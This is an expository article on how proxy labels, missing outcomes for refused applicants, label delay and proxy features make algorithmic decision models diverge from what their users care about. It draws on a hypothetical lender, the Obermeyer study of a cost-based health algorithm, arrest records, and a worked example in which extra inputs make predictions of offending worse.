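# Proxy Labels and Delayed Feedback in Algorithmic Decision Systems

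## How a decision model can differ from the world it acts on

Many organisations use statistical predictions to help make decisions about people. A bank estimates how likely an applicant is to default before it lends. Courts make similar estimates about defendants awaiting trial, and hospitals about patients who might need extra care. More than 60% of Americans live in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

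Organisations everywhere follow much the same procedure, starting from their records of past cases. Each record contains features, which are facts available at the time of the decision (income, past arrears, the age of the oldest account), and a label, which is the outcome recorded later. Training fits a function that estimates the label from the features as closely as the past cases allow. For a new person, the function produces a score, usually a probability, and a threshold turns the score into a decision, such as lending if the estimated risk of default is below 8%. The outcome arrives some time later, and the organisation may then add the case to its records and fit the function again, which is called retraining. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe this pipeline step by step for a loan in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They point out that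 the features and the outcome are both imperfect stand-ins for whatever about the person matters to the decision.

Commercial credit scores follow the pattern closely. FICO, whose scores American lenders use, takes two snapshots of the same person's credit file 24 months apart, according to its *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*. The earlier snapshot supplies the features, and the later one determines whether the person is labeled a good or bad payer. A competing score, VantageScore, took its features from June 2003 files and its outcomes from June 2005, according to a Federal Reserve account.

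### The decision model and the environment

A decision model consists of a predictive model and the rule that turns its scores into decisions. It comes with assumptions about the world, most of them unwritten, such as that default is the outcome to worry about or that next year's applicants will resemble the previous ones. The environment consists of the people and processes that the decisions affect and that produce the outcomes.

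Safety engineers make much the same distinction. In a hazard-analysis method called STPA, every controller contains a "process model", an internal representation of the process it controls, which is separate from the process itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a short definition. For example, a thermostat with its sensor above the radiator can read 21 degrees while the room is cold, even though every part is working as its makers intended.

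*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes lending as a repeating sequence. The decision-maker publishes a model, and the population responds. People's features and outcomes may depend on the model. The decision-maker then observes each person's features and computes a score, but observes the outcome only if the score clears a threshold. So the environment contains at least two things that the lender's files do not: how people would have behaved under a different model, and what would have happened if the lender had lent to the people it turned away.

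### Notation and the causal diagram

Writers on these problems do not share a vocabulary. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and readers still have to check each paper's symbols. Liu and colleagues write Y for the outcome of interest and put a tilde on its recorded stand-in. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use Y* and Y for the same pair. Their symbols are these:

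- X: the features, which the model has.
- Z: facts that a human decision-maker may know and the model has no access to, such as what a social worker hears on the telephone.
- D: the decision. For a loan, D = 1 is acceptance and D = 0 is refusal.
- Y*: the target outcome, which is what the decision-maker really cares about and often cannot observe directly.
- Y: the proxy label, the recorded outcome that the model predicts in place of Y*.

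Typical pairs of Y* and Y are medical need and the cost of care, recidivism and re-arrest, and job performance and a supervisor's review. Model builders often call Y the "ground truth", the outcome they check predictions against, which is harmless only where Y and Y* are the same.

Guerdan and colleagues connect the five quantities in a causal diagram, where an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. The decision D has a human part and an algorithmic part. Arrows run from X to both parts but from Z only to the human part, because a physician can consider a new electrocardiogram that is missing from the algorithm's records. Arrows also run from D to both Y* and Y. In their example, a treatment programme raises a patient's medical costs (Y) while improving the patient's health (Y*). Anyone who uses cost as a measure of sickness will wrongly conclude that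 the programme made the patient sicker.

The diagram has a box between Y*, the outcome that matters, and Y, the recorded outcome. This box is the measurement model, the assumption that links the two. An organisation that simply trains on default as the label is also making an assumption, which is that Y equals Y*. The lines joining X and Z to the outcomes have no arrowheads because the causal direction varies by field. Low income may lead to default, but a disease comes before the test results that reveal it.

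Guerdan and colleagues classify tasks by whether there is an arrow from the decision D to the outcomes. When a model estimates a meal's nutritional content from a photograph, the outcome is decision-independent because the decision doesn't change the meal. Loans, bail and medical treatment have decision-dependent outcomes, since the decision changes what happens or at least determines whether anyone observes it. Laboratory studies of people working with algorithms often use tasks with decision-independent outcomes, while deployed systems are mostly used for tasks with decision-dependent ones.

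Far more can go wrong when the arrow is there. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias in the label, and only measurement error, the mismatch between Y* and Y, can arise without the arrow. The other four depend on it: intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias (past decisions favoured some kinds of people) and confounding (something in Z drove both the past decision and the outcome). The arrow also changes the value of human knowledge. In the nutrition task, a person who knows something the model lacks can correct it. In lending, a loan officer's private knowledge helped determine who got past loans, so it distorts the records on which the developers train the model.

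### A lender with 1,000 applications a month

An invented lender receives 1,000 applications a month, accepts 600 and refuses 400. Its 40% rejection rate is higher than the 16.1% that the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) reported for American consumer credit as a whole over the year to June. The lender uses typical features, X, similar to those considered by Affirm, an American company that lends to shoppers at the checkout: the purchase, the shopper's credit history and their past payments to the company.

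The lender cares whether people can repay without hardship, and in the United Kingdom the law would require it to consider this. Under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules in *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment*, a firm must consider the risk that a customer will not repay on time. It must also consider the risk that the customer cannot repay without borrowing more, missing other payments they are required to make, or suffering significant harm to their finances. In its consultation on these rules, the FCA described the first test as focused on the lender and the second as focused on the borrower, and accepted that the two often overlap considerably.

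What the lender records is default within 24 months, and it can record that only for the people it accepted. Let Y = 1 mean default and Y* = 1 mean that the customer cannot repay without hardship. The lender wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), the probability of hardship given the features, for everyone who applies this month, supposing it lent to them. Its files let it estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability of default among people it accepted, for loans it made at least two years ago. Five gaps separate the two quantities:

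1. The lender measures the wrong outcome, so that a borrower who skips meals to pay every instalment enters the records as a success (a proxy label).
2. Some inputs predict default only because they stand in for something that nobody measured, as a postcode may stand in for secure work (a proxy feature).
3. Outcomes are missing for the 400 refused applicants, and the lender never finds out which of them would have paid (selective labels).
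4. Outcomes are late: at 600 new loans a month, as many as 14,400 loans are inside the 24-month window at any time (label delay).
5. The decision changes the outcome, as when a lender charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate and the rate itself makes default more likely (an intervention effect).

This list partly overlaps with that of Guerdan and colleagues. They leave out proxy features because they were concerned with labels, and delay because they set aside settings in which decisions follow one another over time. They also list selection bias and confounding separately, which make it harder to work out what the missing outcomes would have been, or what the altered outcomes would have been under another decision.

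Which applicants are missing from a lender's outcome data depends partly on the model it was using at the time, so the gaps can change over time. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Affirm began using a new underwriting model that approves some people its earlier models would have declined, including people with no FICO score. A lender that retrains on the borrowers its own model approved creates a feedback loop.

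### Why accuracy on held-out data reveals none of this

Developers normally check a model by fitting it on perhaps 80% of past cases, predicting the labels of the remaining 20%, and comparing the predictions with the recorded labels. This is a good way to detect overfitting, where a model reproduces accidents of its training cases and does badly on any others. But it doesn't detect the five gaps, because the held-out cases come from the same files as the training cases and have the same faults.

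Suppose that 30 of one month's 600 loans ended in default. The developers train a model on 480 of the loans and test it on the other 120, which include 6 defaults. The model ranks the loans perfectly, placing all 6 defaulters as riskier than the 114 borrowers who repaid. But some of those 114 repaid by falling behind on the rent, and the test still counts the model as right about them. The test also leaves out the 400 people the lender refused that month. All the loans are at least two years old, so if postcode indicated secure work when they began, it did so in both sets, and the test cannot show that the local factory has since closed. Any effect the lender's interest rates had on borrowers' chances of repaying is also present in both sets, so the test cannot reveal it.

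The missing applicants alone leave a great deal open. Measure error by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome lies between 0 and 1. If the lender had accepted everybody, on the same terms, its error over all applicants would have been

0.6 × (error on those it accepted) + 0.4 × (error on those it refused).

A held-out test estimates the error on accepted applicants. If that error is 0.04, the error over all applicants could be anywhere from 0.024 to 0.424, based on this arithmetic alone. The lender's scores for the applicants it refused narrow the range somewhat, but their outcomes are unknown.

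Liu and colleagues cite work in which tests of credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. Evaluation can also miss a wrong label. A hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs, for example, looked well calibrated across racial groups as long as evaluators judged it by cost.

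The general reason, according to Guerdan and colleagues, is that building such a tool involves two models. The measurement model links Y* to a recorded outcome, Y, and the prediction model estimates Y from X. Held-out data can test only the prediction model, because nobody has Y* to compare with Y. Five of the methods they reviewed for combining human and machine judgement treat Y and Y* as equivalent. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) similarly criticises research that finds machines to be better predictors than people for typically assuming that the observed outcome perfectly captures the decision-maker's objective. Under that assumption, a loan officer is mistaken to reject an applicant who is likely to repay, even if the applicant could repay only by going hungry.

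Testing a model on another organisation's records is more demanding, and it does expose failures. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, which in outside tests missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. But if two lenders both record default and refuse the same sort of applicant, a model can pass the test at each of them and still have all five gaps.

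Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, argue that organisations should consider validity, roughly whether a predictive tool predicts what its makers intend, when deciding whether to build one. Parts of validity can be tested statistically. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model predicts the intended outcome, or acceptable proxies for it, better than it predicts outcomes it ought not to capture. Passing does not establish that a model is fit for use. If a model fails, the paper recommends reconsidering how the problem was formulated, including whether the task suits prediction, rather than adjusting the model's parameters.

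## Proxy labels: predicting what was recorded instead of what matters

An organisation trains a model on a proxy label because it has no record of the outcome it really cares about. Outcome measurement error is the disagreement between the two, that is, the cases in which Y and Y* differ. With yes-or-no outcomes they can disagree in only two ways. A person may need help without any record of the need, or may have a record of a need that does not exist. Let β be the share of needy people whose need goes unrecorded, and α the share of people without the need whose records wrongly show one. Then

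P(Y = 1) = α + (1 − α − β) × P(Y* = 1).

The size of α and β matters, but it often matters more whether they are the same for everyone.

### Random noise and error that differs between groups

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom need help. Doctors record the need for 80% of those 200 in both groups, miss the rest by chance, and never record a need that isn't there, so the recorded rate is 16% in each group. The model's only feature is which group a person belongs to, and a programme admits anyone whose predicted rate is above 15%, so it admits both groups. The records understate need by a fifth in each group, an error epidemiologists call non-differential. This lowers everyone's score by the same proportion, so the order of the scores is still right. If the organisation knows the recording rate, it can lower its threshold to compensate.

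Now suppose that doctors record need for 90% of the needy people in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates become 18% and 12%, so the same 15% threshold selects only the first group, although both groups are equally needy. A model with more features would have the same problem, but it would be harder to see. People in the first group would pass the threshold if their true chance of needing help was above 16.7%, while people in the second would pass only if it was above 25%.

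Predicting the records more accurately doesn't help. A model that predicted every person's record correctly would select 180 people from one group and 120 from the other, leaving out 20 needy people in the first and 80 in the second. Its accuracy on held-out records would be 100%. More data of the same kind would only make the estimates of the 18% and 12% rates more precise, and extra inputs can make matters worse by helping the model reproduce the pattern of recording.

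Random noise also causes problems, mainly in evaluation. If 80% of needy people are recorded as needy in both groups, a model that found all 200 needy people in a group would appear to have raised 40 false alarms. An organisation can at least estimate this effect and allow for it. But when the error differs between groups by an unknown amount, the organisation can't tell from the records alone which group the model is underserving.

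The lender with 1,000 applications a month could easily have differential error. Some of its borrowers in hardship default, but others keep paying because a parent covers the instalment or because they fall behind on rent instead. If borrowers in one group tend to have parents who can help, their hardship will rarely lead to default, and the lender will underestimate how often its loans hurt them.

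### Medical cost as a label for medical need

The best-known measured case comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can usually see little more than such a tool's outputs, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the label and data on the patients' later health.

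Places in the programme are expensive, so a hospital would ideally give them to the patients who would benefit most. Estimating that benefit is a hard causal problem, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and predict need instead, which is easier. The algorithm's developers simplified the problem further by using cost as a proxy for need. Their model takes a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

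The researchers studied insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their doctor background information and a prompt to consider the programme.

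At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The count of conditions is a crude measure, so the team also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Going by earlier clinical studies, the 5.7 mmHg difference in blood pressure implies a 7.6% difference in the death rate from all causes. The difference in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, implies a 30% difference.

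To estimate how this affected access to the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure doesn't show what a working model could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which no model has in advance. It also treated the number of chronic conditions as a complete measure of need.

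Yet the algorithm was good at predicting cost, which it had been trained to predict. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. The algorithm was close to calibrated on cost, so an auditor who checked only cost would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

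The explanation is that equally sick people did not generate equal costs. On average, Black patients cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as transport, jobs and child care that make appointments hard to keep, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, in which patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

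Diagnoses are imperfect evidence for this, because a diagnosis also requires a visit to a doctor. But if Black patients were less likely to have their illnesses diagnosed, the true gap in health would probably be larger than the measured one.

#### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data, using the same method and features and changing only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested each model on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

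| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly on the usual measures. The model trained on chronic conditions captures nearly as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost, but it almost doubles the proportion of Black patients in the group that gets help. A developer who compared the models only on predictive performance could have picked any of them and would have had no reason to notice this difference.

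Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. In simulations, their share was 18.3% if doctors enrolled patients at random within each score band, and 29.2% if the hospital enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity and that fixing it did not require a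 new kind of algorithm. The new label did need health data, however, and most developers of cost predictors work from insurance claims.

The repair spread through the industry more slowly than the finding. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) wrote that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied were still in use, and that many companies still described predictors of cost as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer wrote that two senators' letters to insurance executives had had a great impact, but did not say how many tools companies had withdrawn or repaired. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the original study in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast from the health policy organisation KFF.

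Much now depends on the hospitals that buy these tools, because the US government is narrowing its own requirements. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors, and provides sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase. If a buyer asks only one question, a useful one is what label the tool was trained to predict.

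### When cost is the real aim

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting cost. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might well benefit most. The rest of the industry agreed. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Cost is plainly the right target for some purposes, such as setting an insurer's budget for next year. The insurer cares about cost itself, so Y and Y* are the same and there is no measurement error.

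A care management programme can't save money just by finding expensive patients. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, these programmes don't reduce costs across the board. They work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost. In the team's experiment, patients selected by predicted avoidable cost accounted for more of the avoidable costs than patients selected by predicted total cost, and 21.0% of them were Black, compared with 14.1% of those selected by total cost. Avoidable cost is still a proxy, because the programme may not be able to prevent emergencies in the patients who have the most.

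If a hospital has thought about it and still insists that it wants to predict total cost, it can't be accused of mismeasuring its target. The dispute is then about Y* itself, and no statistical test can settle whether a hospital should allocate nursing care by expected spending when it knows that equally sick Black patients will get less of it. The hospital still owes its patients consistency, so it can't defend the label by saying that the aim is cost and then describe the programme as help for the sickest. Obermeyer proposed to the Senate that a developer whose algorithm predicts costs should not be able to claim that it predicts needs.

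The law sometimes partly determines what a decision system should aim for. In Britain, the FCA's rules require lenders to consider the borrower's hardship as well as the risk of default.

### Arrests, diagnoses and annotations

Cost is easy to recognize as a substitute for health, but many other proxy labels have the same name as the thing they stand for, which makes the difference between the two easier to miss.

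Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the tools they use predict whether police will arrest the defendant again. Arrest records omit crimes that nobody reported or solved, and they include arrests of innocent people. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. Suppose that 20% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one and 30% in the other. The recorded rates are 12% and 6%. A court that detains people with a predicted rate above 10% will detain only those from the more heavily policed neighbourhood.

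The scores are skewed in the same way as in the medical example, but here a high score leads to detention instead of help. The harm therefore falls on people who are recorded more thoroughly than everyone else, rather than on people who are under-recorded.

Some evaluators of these tools count only arrests for violent crimes, in the hope that police enforce those laws more evenly. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police records of violent incidents in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016. They found racial disparities in the likelihood of arrest, but the size and even the direction of the disparities depended on the characteristics of the crime. Arrest rates also varied greatly from place to place. So it isn't safe to treat arrests for violent crimes as an unbiased label, or to correct them by a single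 factor that assumes the bias always runs in one direction.

A recorded diagnosis is also a proxy, though it may seem more reliable than an arrest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, looked at what predicts a recorded stroke among emergency department patients. Earlier strokes and heart disease were strong predictors, as any doctor would expect, but so were accidental injuries, sinusitis and screening for colon cancer. A stroke enters the records only if the patient goes to hospital and sees a doctor who suspects a stroke and orders the right tests. Sinusitis doesn't cause strokes, but people who see a doctor about it are the sort of people who go to hospital and get tested. A model trained on the records therefore learns a mixture of who has strokes and who uses a lot of health care.

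The missed strokes aren't spread evenly. According to *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data*, doctors more often fail to diagnose a stroke in time to treat it when the patient is Black, Hispanic, female, an older person on Medicare, or from a rural area. A hospital that used recorded strokes to decide whom to test more carefully could direct extra tests to the people who already get them.

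Human annotations can be accurate and still be the wrong labels if the annotators answered a different question from the one the model has to decide. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, asked some participants whether an item, such as an outfit in a photograph, broke a rule. They asked others only whether the features that the rule prohibits were present. Participants were more likely to report the prohibited features than to judge that the rule had been broken, presumably because people make allowances when they judge. Models trained on the descriptions were therefore harsher than models trained on the judgements. Accurate descriptions can thus give the wrong labels for a model that judges whether people have broken a rule, although a developer might reasonably expect to derive the judgements from them.

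Developers increasingly use language models to write labels. Our lender might have one read transcripts of its telephone calls and mark whether each customer is in hardship. This is cheap, and it may work better than using default as the label. But if the language model tended to miss hardship when customers described it indirectly, a second model trained on its labels would learn to miss it too. Testing the second model on more labels from the same source would measure only how well the two models agreed.

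Labels that are accurate on average can still bias a statistical analysis. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) found substantial bias when social scientists treat imperfect labels as correct, even if 80–90% of them are right, because the mistakes can be related to what the researcher is studying. The paper proposes having experts label a random sample of the documents and using their disagreements with the original labels to correct the estimates from the rest.

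### Testing a proxy label

The most direct test is to measure Y* on a sample of people, where that is possible. The lender could telephone 300 randomly chosen borrowers who had repaid in full and ask whether they had missed other bills or gone without food to do it. If 45 said yes, about 15% of its recorded successes would be failures by the standard it claims to care about. It could then compare the rate between groups. The borrowers in the worst trouble may not answer, and what counts as hardship is partly a matter of opinion. Many target outcomes, such as undetected crime, cannot be measured even this roughly.

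Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or political trust, which they call constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) adapts social scientists' measurement methods to the labels and features in machine learning. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing give similar results, and valid if it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Medical cost is very reliable, since two clerks who add up the same bills will get the same total, but this doesn't show that it is a valid measure of need.

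Content validity is whether a measure covers everything the construct includes, which people must judge by thinking about the construct. Default has poor content validity as a measure of hardship because it leaves out borrowers who go hungry to make their payments. Convergent validity is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, which a statistician can check by correlation. Cost would do well on that check as a measure of sickness because sick people cost more than healthy people, but a strong correlation over all patients is compatible with a $1,801 gap in cost between equally sick patients of different races.

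It is more revealing to compare groups on several outcomes at the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with diagnoses, blood tests and costs. Any one of these may be faulty. When measures with different faults point the same way, though, a fault in one of them is a less likely explanation. The method works best if the outcomes come from different sources. Three measures calculated from the same insurance claims could all miss the patient who never saw a doctor. Outsiders can carry out this sort of check without access to a model's inner workings, because they need only its scores and some outcome data. Obermeyer recommended to the Senate that public health programmes evaluate algorithms this way before paying for them, on independent data and against an openly stated target. (Obermeyer also co-founded a company that offers such evaluations, free of charge.)

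Where no better outcome exists, an analyst can calculate how wrong the label would have to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) developed a sensitivity analysis of this sort in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, treating arrest as a noisy version of offending. On two real criminal justice datasets, they found that even small biases in the labels could call the results of a fairness evaluation into question. The same idea applies to the two groups with recorded rates of 18% and 12%. If doctors record 90% of the need in the first group, its true rate is 20%. The second group's true rate would be 13.3% if doctors recorded 90% of its need, 20% if they recorded 60%, and 24% if they recorded 50%. The first group is therefore needier only if doctors record more than 60% of the need in the second. The analysis doesn't provide the true recording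 rate, but the organisation can use it to identify which fact it most needs to find out and whether its conclusion depends on an indefensible guess.

The Oracle Test is a thought experiment that requires no data. Developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still be wrong with using it. In the care management example, a perfect forecast of costs would still rank Black patients below equally sick white patients, which was most of what was wrong with the real algorithm. If the imagined model still looks objectionable, collecting more data to predict the same label is a waste of effort. The test doesn't measure how large a problem is, though, and developers can miss problems they don't think of. Because the test assumes perfect prediction, a label that passes may still produce a bad model.

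Causal tests are meant to show why a label differs between groups. One group may have lower medical costs because it is healthier, or because its members get less care when they are equally ill. Only the second reason makes cost a biased label. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal diagrams to separate effects of group membership that reach the label through the target outcome, Y*, from effects that bypass it. Comparing the labels of people from different groups who have the same Y* would in principle isolate the effects that bypass it, but the analyst has only some measurement of Y*, and a poor one can mislead. For example, if the analyst measures health by counting chronic conditions, a group whose conditions are more severe will have higher costs at the same count. The label will then look biased in that group's favour even if doctors spend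 the same on equally sick people. The results also depend on the diagram's assumptions, such as which arrows the analyst left out, and the data usually can't confirm all of them.

Whichever of these tests is used, someone still has to decide what Y* is. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* checks that a model isn't better at predicting some outcome it ought to ignore, which also requires someone to say which outcomes those are. A single label often leaves out some of the decision-maker's aims, however well it measures the others.

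### How people choose a label

Developers often choose a label by trying several and checking how well a model predicts each. New software makes this much faster. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) ran an experiment on how the extra speed affects people's choices.

The participants were 48 people from science and engineering fields who had completed at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. They used a survey of students during the COVID-19 pandemic to choose labels for two models. One model was to identify students whose academic performance had suffered because of the pandemic, and the other was to identify students whose mental health had suffered. No survey question measured either directly. For each model, participants could use one of ten yes-or-no survey outcomes or join two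 with "or", which gave 55 possible labels. Guo and colleagues picked the outcomes so that the more relevant labels tended to be harder to predict.

Whenever a participant tried a label, the software trained a model and displayed its sensitivity, the proportion of positive cases it found. The researchers also scored each label's relevance, using a language model to measure how similar in meaning the label's description was to the description of the goal. In a check with four students, this score agreed with the students' judgements about as well as the students agreed with one another.

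Each participant used two of the four versions of the software, one for each task. The baseline version made no recommendations. A second version listed labels in order of relevance, and a third in order of sensitivity. The fourth started with the labels on the Pareto front, those for which no alternative was better on one measure without being worse on the other.

People who used the baseline version or the version ranked by sensitivity chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant to the goal. Their labels were more than one standard deviation less relevant than those chosen with either version that displayed relevance. The baseline result is more worrying because that version showed people a sensitivity score but did nothing else to steer them towards it. On average, they started with highly relevant labels and moved towards ones that scored better. Guo and colleagues call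 this "performance bias". Participants didn't seem to notice it, and described their final choices as moderately relevant whichever version they had used.

Displaying relevance reduced the drift. Participants also seemed to need less effort with the Pareto version. They looked at 8.5 different labels on average, compared with 14.8 in the baseline version, and took 286 seconds instead of 402, though the difference in time was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

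The experiment could be called circular, because two versions displayed the same relevance score that the researchers then used to grade the choices. Guo and colleagues partly address this by recalculating relevance from the participants' own comparisons of pairs of labels, and they found the same pattern. Giving up some relevance is also not always a mistake. They give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where doctors would most like a warning 12 hours ahead but may get more use out of a reliable warning at three or six hours. The experiment had no correct answer for judging such a trade-off.

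The participants were students who worked for at most 15 minutes on each task, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts may pay less attention to a performance figure because they have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful. The care management case gives some reason to doubt this, since professional developers and actuaries across a whole industry settled on cost. A relevance score of this kind would not have helped them much, because it compares the wording of two descriptions, and the words "medical cost" don't indicate that hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones.

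## Proxy features: inputs that stand in for something else

A proxy feature is an input that helps a model predict the label because it is related to something nobody measured. The invented lender's postcodes, for example, are related to secure work, which the lender did not measure.

A proxy label is a fault in a model's target, and a proxy feature is a weakness in its inputs. The same kind of record can be both, as in the care management algorithm, which used one year's medical costs as an input to predict the next year's. A model with a perfect label can still rely on proxy features such as postcodes. But the two faults interact, so a feature that would be useful with an accurate label can do a lot of damage with a faulty one.

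### What a feature can stand in for

Some features stand in for an unmeasured cause of the outcome. A lender might estimate how stable an applicant's job is from the number of days they worked in the past three years. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that this measure is biased against women who took maternity leave. The count may be useful on average, but it misjudges people whose work history is a poor guide to their job security. A feature can also stop tracking the cause it stands in for, as the lender's postcodes did when the local factory closed.

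Some features stand in for a protected trait, such as race or sex, that the law or the organisation's own policy forbids the model to use. Where ethnic groups tend to live in different areas, a postcode gives some information about an applicant's ethnicity even if the application form doesn't record it. If loan officers used to mark down applicants from one group, a model trained on their decisions will learn to mark down applicants from the postcodes where that group lives.

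A feature can also reflect how closely someone is watched. A person's arrest count depends on what they did and on how many police were nearby. Diagnoses depend partly on how often a person sees a doctor, which is why sinusitis predicted recorded strokes in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study. They warn that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so a model can magnify existing errors. The risk is greatest when the same scrutiny produces both the feature and the label, because the two will then be correlated even if the feature is unrelated to the true outcome.

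A postcode can do all three at once, and its correlation with the label doesn't show how much of its predictive power comes from each.

### Why more inputs can make predictions worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, assuming that training will ignore whatever doesn't help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this assumption can be wrong when the label is a proxy.

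A small example is enough to see why. Let B0 be a person's past offending and Z the level of policing where they live. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so 0 is the average and negative numbers are below average. They are also independent, which means that people in heavily policed areas offend no more than anyone else. The other quantities are:

- Past arrests: A0 = B0 + Z
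- Future offending: B1 = 0.5 × B0 + noise
- Future arrests: A1 = B1 + Z

A court wants to predict future offending but has records only of arrests, so it trains its model to predict the arrest label A1. The errors below count only avoidable error, because no model can predict the noise.

Suppose first that the model uses only past arrests. The covariance of A1 and A0 is 1.5 and the variance of A0 is 2, so the best prediction of future arrests is 0.75 × A0. This prediction is off by 0.25 × (Z − B0) for future arrests, for an average squared error of 0.125. For offending, it is off by 0.25 × B0 + 0.75 × Z, for an average squared error of 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625.

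When Z is added as an input, the model can compute past offending exactly, because B0 = A0 − Z. Its best prediction of future arrests becomes 0.5 × (A0 − Z) + Z, or 0.5 × A0 + 0.5 × Z, and the avoidable error on arrests falls to 0. But this prediction equals 0.5 × B0 + Z, so it misses future offending by Z, and the average squared error rises to 1.

| Inputs | Prediction | Avoidable error on arrests | Avoidable error on offending |
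|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.75 × A0 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Past arrests and policing | 0.5 × A0 + 0.5 × Z | 0 | 1 |

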